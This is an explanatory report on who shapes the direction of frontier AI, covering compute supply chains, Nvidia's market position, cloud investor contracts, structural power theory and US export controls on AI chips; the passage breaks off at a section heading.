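# Who Sets the Direction of Frontier AI, and How Formal Governance Compares

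## What does it mean to set the direction of frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer legal and medical questions, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

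Many people influence what frontier AI models become, including officials who refuse export licences, legislators who pass safety laws and chief executives who postpone releases. They act at different points in a model's life, and some of the changes they make last much longer than others. Comparing them first requires knowing how a developer makes a model and at which points someone has a choice.

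### How a frontier model comes about

Training frontier AI requires chips that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, and few firms can design or manufacture the best ones. A developer or a cloud company installs tens of thousands of them in a data centre and links them so that they work as one machine. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and count it in chips or in operations (FLOP). Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, reports that one frontier developer has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider, and puts the largest cloud companies' expected spending on new infrastructure at about $700 billion for the year.

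The developer then starts the training run, feeding the model text, code and images in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and after each batch the software adjusts the model weights, the numbers that store what the model learns, so that the predictions improve slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips finish in about 87 days, and 10,000 chips take twice as long.

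The raw model is good at continuing text and bad at following instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards it for results that human raters or automatic checks approve, such as code that passes its tests. The developer also trains it to refuse certain requests. Capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A developer can therefore change what a model does without a new building or a new training run from scratch, and a count of large training runs can miss such changes.

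Staff usually work with the model first. They test it, but they may also use it to write the company's own code or to help with research on its successor, so a model can have effects before the public knows it exists. Release then tends to go in steps, from selected partners to paying customers to everyone, but it sometimes stops early. Stanger recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it by invitation to about 50 vetted partners.

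How users get access to a model matters as much as when they get it. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and have customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, add filters, close an account or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them and has enough compute can run the model, train it to stop refusing requests and keep a copy indefinitely. Stanger points out, though, that the maker of an AI agent running on a personal computer still controls the agent if the maker wrote its permissions and can revise them.

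The choice between keeping a model on the developer's servers and publishing its weights also determines which safeguards can work. Developers increasingly combine protections during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A developer that has published the weights can no longer do most of the monitoring.

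### The decisions that make up direction

Along this path, five decisions determine which models exist, what they can do and who may use them:

- How much compute companies build, and who gets it. The second half matters because the sellers are often rivals of the buyers: Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), by Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, notes that a few cloud providers hold much of the computing power and that many of them also develop models.
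- What a developer trains: how large a model, on which data, and for which skills. Rewarding a model for finishing day-long programming jobs yields a different product from rewarding it for pleasant conversation.
- Which safeguards apply. Many developers set this out in a safety framework, a document of their own that lists which capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt.
- When a model comes out, to whom, and whether as a service or as weights.
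- When work stops, whether that means ending a training run, pausing internal use or withdrawing a model that already has customers.

These choices come in roughly this order, and early ones narrow later ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project that found regulatory attention concentrated on deployment, operation and monitoring. It concludes that governance often arrives after developers have settled the design, when the effects are hard to undo. That is a real concern, but counting where rules cluster does not measure what each rule achieves. A strict condition on release can also influence earlier decisions, because a developer that knows its model will have to pass a test may train it differently.

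### A test of effective influence

Effective influence is how much an actor's choice changes the outcome before others can undo it or work around it. It depends on whether the actor can start something that would not otherwise happen, stop something, or redirect something already under way, and on how long others would need to undo the choice or work around it.

A hypothetical example shows why the last question deserves as much attention as the others. A developer orders 100,000 chips for a training run that should take six months, but the supplier cuts the order by a fifth. The developer starts the run with 80,000 chips and steadily adds replacements until it has 90,000 at the end of six months, after which it finds no more. It has averaged 85,000 chips and done 85 per cent of the planned work, so the run takes a seventh month to finish. Every later run of the same size, on 90,000 chips,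 takes about 20 days longer than it would have with the full order.

Meanwhile, an agency orders the developer to take its current product offline for three weeks. Every customer loses access at once, which the supplier could not have caused, and regains it on day 22. The developer keeps using the chips to train its next model during the shutdown and releases that model on the planned date.

| Question | Supplier cuts the order by a fifth | Agency halts the product for three weeks |
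| --- | --- | --- |
| Start something? | Only by sending the 20,000 chips to another buyer | No |
| Stop something? | No, the run only slows down | Yes, completely |
| Redirect something? | Yes, if a rival developer gets the chips | Only if the agency sets conditions for the product's return |
| How long does the effect last? | Beyond the first year, as half the gap stays open | 21 days |

The supplier has more lasting influence than the agency, although the agency has a veto. This ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developer could replace all the missing chips at a steady pace within one month, the supplier's cut would delay its work by about three days. If the agency required a new safeguard before the product could return, and the safeguard stayed in place, the agency's influence would outlast the halt. A developer that expects further halts may also change its plans in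 advance. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 raises the same questions about a real product.

The test measures how far a choice's effects spread and how long they last, not whether the choice was wise. Three weeks can also matter a great deal if somebody uses them to fix a dangerous flaw.

"Actor" means a person, a company or a public body. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would add certain AI systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about function and does not attribute personhood to the systems. Most of their examples, such as approving loans or curating information, concern what systems do once in use, whereas the five decisions above concern what developers build and release.

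### Where influence comes from

Governments can legally overrule companies but often hold back. The political scientist Charles Lindblom offered an explanation in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that a government cannot compel people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. A reform that makes investment less attractive brings unemployment or a sluggish economy, without any conspiracy. Politicians expect this and drop the reform. This is the structural power of business, and it works even if no company lobbies.

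Farrell and Newman (2016) argue in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* that firms have structural power when they can threaten to take their capital elsewhere, and that states can sometimes make this threat ineffective. European privacy regulators did so by extending their rules beyond Europe, so that companies could no longer escape them by moving abroad. For AI, this suggests that a company gains more structural power from a data centre it is still planning, which it can offer to several governments in turn, than from one it has already built.

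Companies also depend on the state. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, Culpepper (2016) gives the example of large American banks, which the economy needs but which earn most of their money in the United States and so depend on the goodwill of its authorities. He argues that structural power is neither automatic nor certain to prevail. Older scholarship struggled to explain why companies lose political fights quite often. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2015) proposes asking which companies have leverage over the state and which states can play companies off against each other.

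Public attention is one thing that shifts the balance. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) writes, "Business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters pay little attention, organised managers shape the rules through their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators. Culpepper (2011) considers these more important than campaign donations in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, a later discussion of his thesis, explains that expertise also helps managers, because governments need it to understand technical questions. Culpepper's evidence comes mainly from rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, because few voters follow the wording of a compute threshold, while a serious accident would make AI front-page news.

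A second source of influence is the structure of supply chains and networks. A chokepoint is a step that few firms or states control and that is slow to replace. The standard account, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), describes the world economy as nodes with ties between them. New participants tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

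Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. It had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 and served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted cheaper and safer messages and did not plan to build a tool of statecraft, but the United States and its allies could use it as one.

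According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. With internet traffic, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries out of the network. Hubs also do not last forever. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless as a way to bypass them.

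Farrell and Newman write about weaponized interdependence as a practice of states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more broadly, as "an actor" exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Under this definition, a chip maker or a cloud provider could qualify as well as a government.

### Private decision, executive discretion and formal venues

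Legitimacy is a separate question from influence, and it depends partly on how an actor decides. A private decision is one that a company, its board or its investors make under company law and contract, such as Anthropic's restriction of its April model to invited partners. Executive discretion is power that an official may use case by case under an existing statute. A formal venue is a legislature, regulator, court or treaty body that decides under public rules and a set procedure.

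Export control agencies are hard to classify, so this report classifies their decisions by the procedure used rather than by the type of agency. An export control is a legal requirement to hold a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons or places. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS is a public body acting under a statute, as regulators are, but it can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a new law, a published draft or a chance for outsiders to comment first. Such decisions count as executive discretion. When BIS consults the public on a general rule before adopting it, it acts much more like a formal venue.

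Some arrangements combine government and private decisions. According to Stanger, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency designates as "covered frontier models". The order is an executive act, but participation is voluntary, so each developer also makes a private decision about whether to take part. The benchmarking process is classified, and the public will not see the implementing framework that a handful of companies received in August.

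Secrecy of this kind matters for accountability, a term people often use loosely for good government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, in a way that can be checked, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, a forced resignation, or a veto by which the forum blocks or amends the decision.

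Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, Bovens argues, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise the information. Consulting interested groups before a decision does not count either, since accountability concerns past conduct. He allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, as long as the other elements are present. A company's safety framework could in principle meet the definition if some forum could question the company about it and the company faced consequences for a bad answer.

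An organization can influence frontier AI without being accountable for it, and the reverse is also possible. A supplier may delay a model by a month without having to explain why to anyone, while a regulator may have to justify every step in court and change very little.

### The view that nobody steers

A rival account holds that competitive pressure sets the direction, so searching for the people in charge is a mistake. Model performance improves fairly predictably with more compute and data, so every developer can see roughly the same next step. A developer that doesn't take it loses customers, staff and investors to one that does. Suppliers sell to whoever pays, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Executives approve the decisions, but anyone else in their position would have approved much the same ones.

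Lindblom's argument lends this some support. In Farrelly's summary, the inducements that discipline governments also direct and control many business leaders. Farrell and Newman likewise trace highly centralised networks to the separate choices of many firms, none of which can easily change the result afterwards. Neither work is about AI, and a general tendency of markets does not show how much freedom a particular company has.

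The view makes testable predictions. If it is right, when one developer holds back a model, a rival should release a comparable one within months. If a supplier withholds chips from one buyer, they should go to another, with little change in what the industry trains overall. A new chief executive should make hardly any difference. Evidence against the view would be a case where one actor's choice had a lasting effect that competitors had the means and motive to undo but didn't.

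The view is plausible as a claim about speed and capability. It is weaker on safeguards and access, where developers under similar commercial pressure have chosen differently. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic withheld those of their flagship models. Competition also depends partly on rules. In the Brookings commentary, Wheeler and Baer ask whether the future of AI will be decided by a few chief executives or by competitive markets "operating within rules set in the public interest". They count competition as part of the remedy, whereas in the rival account it is the reason nobody can slow down. The two positions are closer than they look, because a rule that binds all developers changes what competition rewards, which no developer can do alone.

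## Who controls the supply of chips and computing power?

The view that nobody steers frontier AI is more plausible for chips if many firms can do each job in the supply chain and customers can replace any one of them quickly.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chip factory prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a pattern. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, buys these machines and makes chips that other companies design. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which means mounting a processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so data can move between them fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Nvidia designs the processor and writes the software for programming it. Cloud companies use the finished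 chips themselves or rent them to developers.

The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share in the table below, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The last two shares are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports the one for chips, and Epoch AI publishes the one for data centres. The replacement times are rough estimates because nobody outside China has had to replace one of these suppliers at full scale.

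| Step | Suppliers | Latest share | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | More than ten years |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC, with Samsung and SMIC far behind | TSMC: 72.5% of contract manufacturing, April–June 2026 | One to two years to adapt a design to another factory, three or more to build one |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Together 88% of all DRAM sales, July–September 2026 | About three years for a new factory |
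| AI chip design and software | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia: 62.5% of computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | Days to a year to move software, several years to design a competitive chip |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and many smaller firms | The five together: 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 | One to three years to build |

ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV light from a laboratory idea into a machine for mass production. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, but it has partly worked around this by mass-producing 7-nanometre chips with older machines, exposing the same layer several times, according to *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場* (莊, 2026), a Taiwanese article on China's chip market. ASML has little influence on AI from month to month. Machines it has already delivered keep running, so refusing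 an order reduces output only years later, and ASML doesn't choose which chips its customers print.

TSMC's choices take effect sooner. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production lines are running at full capacity and that it held a record 72.5 per cent of the global foundry market in the second quarter. That share includes phone chips and other products, and probably understates TSMC's position in AI. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), the chips that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI design for themselves. Nvidia and its challengers therefore compete for the same production lines.

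HBM is a type of DRAM memory, and suppliers could rank differently in HBM than in DRAM overall. Samsung sells the most DRAM, but Nvidia buys its HBM mainly from SK Hynix. The Chinese company CXMT already has 9 per cent of DRAM sales. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) attributes CXMT's growth to ordinary memory and quotes an analyst who sees the company's expansion into HBM as the open question.

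Memory makers sell much of their output years ahead. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has promised 14 large customers at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity for flash memory, which computers use for storage. Counterpoint expects most new flash capacity to arrive in 2029 or later. If HBM factories take about as long to build, a buyer without a contract today has few options before 2029.

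Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Based on the latest shares, DRAM scores about 2,800, AI chip design about 4,600 and contract manufacturing at least 5,300. The chip design score calls for some caution because it counts Google as a competitor for Nvidia's customers, although Google has kept most of its chips for its own data centres.

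Concentration at one step can also spread to the next. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds large economies of scale and scope in frontier models and discusses two risks to competition. The market could tip towards one winner, and firms could integrate vertically, so that a supplier of compute also owns or favours a developer. Google already supplies compute and develops models.

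### What Nvidia decides

Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November 2026, five days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, 56 per cent of it from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers.

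Nvidia decides when a new generation of hardware comes out and how much better it is. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article, reports Epoch AI's modelled estimates of how many long agent tasks a chip can serve at once. By these estimates, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many as the older H200, and Vera Rubin about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. Real gains may well be smaller, since the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput in a check with the model Kimi K3.

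Nvidia also sets its prices, though it doesn't change them from day to day. It is absorbing the higher cost of components on existing orders, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent. It plans to raise prices for its next financial year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said on the results call that demand still exceeds supply.

In an ordinary market, price determines who gets scarce goods. Because Nvidia honours old prices and has more orders than chips, it has to decide whom to serve first. Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids sending them to data centres that aren't ready for them. There is no published rule that outsiders can use to check this.

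Even a short delay in chip deliveries can leave a fast-growing developer with much less computing power than it planned for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If all deliveries to a developer growing at that rate slip by one month, it has 11 per cent less compute than planned at any given moment. With a three-month slip, it has 29 per cent less, or about 10 per cent less if only a third of its new chips come from the late supplier. The gap closes once deliveries catch up, so the way suppliers allocate chips mainly affects who reaches a given capability first.

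Nvidia also reserves capacity from its suppliers, which may matter more in the long run. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion within two quarters, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. It expects to take $203 billion of this in its next financial year. Kress indicated that Nvidia could also prepay suppliers to help them expand faster. AMD and Google can't use the memory and packaging that Nvidia has booked, however good their chip designs are.

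Software makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Most AI code runs on chips through a layer of libraries, and Nvidia's layer is called CUDA. AMD says its own tools and CUDA's are not directly interchangeable, though it offers a program that helps translate supported code. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the chips mentioned in papers, finds that Nvidia remained researchers' default in 2026, although mentions of AMD nearly doubled to 472. New methods therefore tend to work on Nvidia's chips first.

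In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia promised to leave the site open. The purchase gives a chip maker a role in distributing models. Nvidia could, for example, give more prominence to models that run best on its hardware. There is no evidence that it plans to do this, but a promise of openness binds it less than a legal duty would.

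Finally, Nvidia gives customers financial backing. Nvidia (2025) announced plans to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. By November 2026 it had also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Of that, $105 billion is credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Another $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies let Nvidia sell the hardware and then take part of the rent above a guaranteed minimum. A guarantee of this size can determine whether lenders finance a project.

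### Could developers do without Nvidia?

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from about a quarter to over four fifths, depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue from AI chips, 2023–2025 | 83% |
| Capacity for agent tasks in all chips sold by mid-2026 (Blackwell generation only) | 73% |
| Computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | 62.5% |
| Number of AI chips shipped in 2027 (forecast) | 33.1% |
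| Capacity in large AI developers' announced deals, for 2026 and later | 28% |

The first and last rows come from a J.P. Morgan analyst, as reported in Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). The forecast is by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). Unit counts make Nvidia look weak because many of its rivals' chips are smaller. Announced deals may never turn into data centres. Computing power shipped is probably the best measure of who supplies frontier AI now, though imperfect. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its figures for Amazon are the least certain.

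Google comes second on that measure with 25.4 per cent, followed by Amazon with 4.6, AMD with 4.1 and Huawei with 3.2. Nvidia has had at least 58 per cent in every quarter since the start of 2025.

Google's chips, called TPUs, are the clearest evidence that Nvidia doesn't control the frontier. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs account for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. DIGITIMES expects more than 8 million TPUs to ship in 2027, partly because Anthropic and Meta are buying them.

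An outside developer can spread its risk across suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's processors. In April 2026 it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and it has signed for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI has a 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD and is developing its own chip with Broadcom, a design company, for another 10 gigawatts.

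The software barrier may also be getting lower. The J.P. Morgan report cites an unnamed leading developer that said adapting and deploying its models on AMD chips used to take six to twelve months, but could now take three days with help from its own AI model. This is one anecdote without details, and it concerns running models rather than training them. If other developers can do the same, CUDA will protect Nvidia much less than it has so far.

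A developer that leaves Nvidia still depends on a few other suppliers. Broadcom and a smaller competitor, Marvell, have roughly 95 per cent of the market for helping companies design their own AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. A DIGITIMES analyst argues that Google is ahead because it orders enough to secure Taiwanese manufacturing, packaging and materials through its design partners, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cannot do as smoothly. Joe Saluzzi, a stock trader quoted in Hindustan Times, has heard from data centre operators that they can buy other companies' chips "as long as those companies can supply them".

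Substitutes for Nvidia's chips have gained the most ground in China, mainly because the US and Chinese governments restricted Nvidia's sales there. Estimates of market share vary widely. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia supplied 34 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28 per cent (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026). Bernstein, an investment research firm, measures sales by value and puts Huawei at about 50 per cent and Nvidia at 8 per cent. TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of the market this year (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). The estimates differ partly because IDC counts units while Bernstein counts money, and IDC didn't specify whether its Nvidia figure included smuggled chips.

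China still trails in compute despite these figures. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Huawei's chips lag by about a generation in the heavy calculations needed for large training runs, but they do better at running finished models.

Nvidia's control is therefore strongest over buyers who are too small to design their own chips or reserve factory capacity. Google can largely do without Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI can get part of the additional computing power they need from other suppliers within a year or two, while a university or start-up usually uses whatever chips the cloud companies have bought.

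### What clouds and investors decide

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute has risen from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Stanger, who criticises private control of AI infrastructure, writes that the same firm trains the model and owns the infrastructure it runs on, which describes Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

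| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (in H100 equivalents) | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google owns more compute than any other company, but its research division, DeepMind, had no clear lead over OpenAI. Google has to split its chips among DeepMind, its other products and cloud customers, some of whom compete with DeepMind. How it splits them is one of the more important decisions about frontier AI, and outsiders can only estimate the shares.

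Cloud companies also decide how much to build. Goldman Sachs projected that the five US hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology companies, as reported second-hand in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year and notes that this spending consumes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Customers have already promised to pay for much of it. Tunguz (2026), an investor, counts more than $2 trillion of contracted demand at the four largest clouds. Data centres take years to build, and local voters sometimes stop them, so the 2026 budgets largely determine how much compute developers can rent in 2027 and 2028.

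Google and Amazon both hold minority stakes in Anthropic, but whatever influence they have over it comes more from renting it compute than from owning its shares. Google's stake is close to a purely financial holding. The New York Times reported in March 2025, from court documents, that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Amazon had invested $8 billion by late 2024.

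Microsoft's contract with OpenAI goes further. Under the terms that the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI. The shares and a portion of revenue give it returns, but several other terms affect research or release:

- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so OpenAI cannot keep a finished model from Microsoft in the way it can from the public.
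- Microsoft may see confidential research methods until 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, if that comes first.
- OpenAI may publish the weights of models that meet agreed capability criteria. The clause would be unnecessary if Microsoft had no say over open release.
- OpenAI had to sell access for other companies' software through Microsoft's cloud. Its models are now also available through Amazon's, as Epoch AI mentions, so this restriction has since ended or loosened.

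Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute orders. That right had let it influence where OpenAI trained and on which chips. None of the announced terms lets Microsoft veto a release or order OpenAI to train a particular model, but the companies have not published the full contract.

Terms of this kind are common. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (US Federal Trade Commission staff, 2025) examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The report found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Such a spending commitment also ties the developer's engineers to the chips in that cloud.

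When a chip maker guarantees part of a deal to supply an AI developer with chips, it helps to decide which chips the developer uses, and takes a loss if the developer cannot pay. The guarantee gives it no known right over the developer's models. Broadcom backed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, according to a Bloomberg report that Hindustan Times cites. Nvidia has said that it would cover up to 25 per cent of such a deal.

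A stock market listing brings in more owners and requires a company to publish its accounts and risks. The new shareholders' influence depends on the votes attached to their shares. Meta's shares trade publicly, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through a special class of stock. Hindustan Times mentions a $10 billion Nvidia investment in Anthropic's listing, which would make Nvidia part-owner of a customer that also buys from its competitors. Listings can also change the supply of chips. CXMT plans a second memory chip factory in Beijing after its own listing.

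### Do suppliers only follow demand?

Suppliers can object that they build what customers order and sell it to whoever pays, and much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI describes how the company then obtained more compute. In April alone, Anthropic signed expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Even xAI, a rival, then rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre it had built for its own use, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

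Nvidia's total sales also change little when it cannot serve some buyers. A DIGITIMES analyst estimates, in 聯合新聞網, that Chinese demand through all channels, including smuggling and rented data centres abroad, accounts for 15 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data centre business. New US rules are meant to close those channels, but she expects no effect on sales before the end of 2026, because supply is so short that Nvidia can send the chips to someone else. On the view that nobody steers frontier AI, we would expect total sales to hold up like this. The resulting models may still differ, since a Chinese developer and an American cloud company would use the chips differently.

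The objection is weaker on timing, because demand explains why the industry wants more chips than it can get but not which customers have to wait. Suppliers also influence demand when they help to finance it. For example, Nvidia's $105 billion of credit support helps make possible OpenAI's 20-year leases in Ohio, which count as demand for Nvidia's hardware.

Developers can still get computing power during a shortage by outbidding other buyers. The five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the rest went to uses such as advertising, recommendation systems and smaller models. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of this year's rise of about 30 per cent in hourly chip rental prices.

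That room may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. From then on, they cannot grow faster than the world total, however much they offer for chips. The pace of frontier AI would then depend on how many factories TSMC and the memory makers had decided to build several years earlier.

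Suppliers influence how much compute a developer gets, when it arrives and on which chips, but they have not visibly told a developer which skills to train or which safeguards to apply. They also have little commercial reason to refuse a paying customer for long. Nvidia leaves data centre sales to China out of its forecast because, as The Standard reports, the US government restricts what it may ship and the Chinese government makes Chinese companies seek approval for the chips that remain legal.

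## How do export control agencies decide who gets the chips?

An American company needs the US government's permission to sell its best AI chips to a Chinese customer. Officials can grant, refuse or withdraw that permission under existing law without asking Congress, and since 2022 they have changed their minds about Nvidia's products several times.

### The law and its tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It sets broad aims and leaves the details to the executive branch, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turns the aims into binding requirements in the Export Administration Regulations. Democrats who objected to chip sales to China in December 2025 quoted one of these aims, which is to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other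 country", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

Under these regulations, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The Commerce Control List describes the items and sets technical thresholds. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia built for China, has a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which milder controls can begin.

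The Entity List names companies and other organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods that factories abroad make with American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories, and again in 2024 to cover more chips and chipmaking machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so the US government can claim jurisdiction over chips that never enter the United States. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect depends on this legal reach.

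When a company applies for a licence, BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, which normally have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees to cabinet level and, rarely, to the president. BIS also decides in advance how favourably to treat different types of application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while "case-by-case" review starts with no expected outcome.

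### What a letter skips

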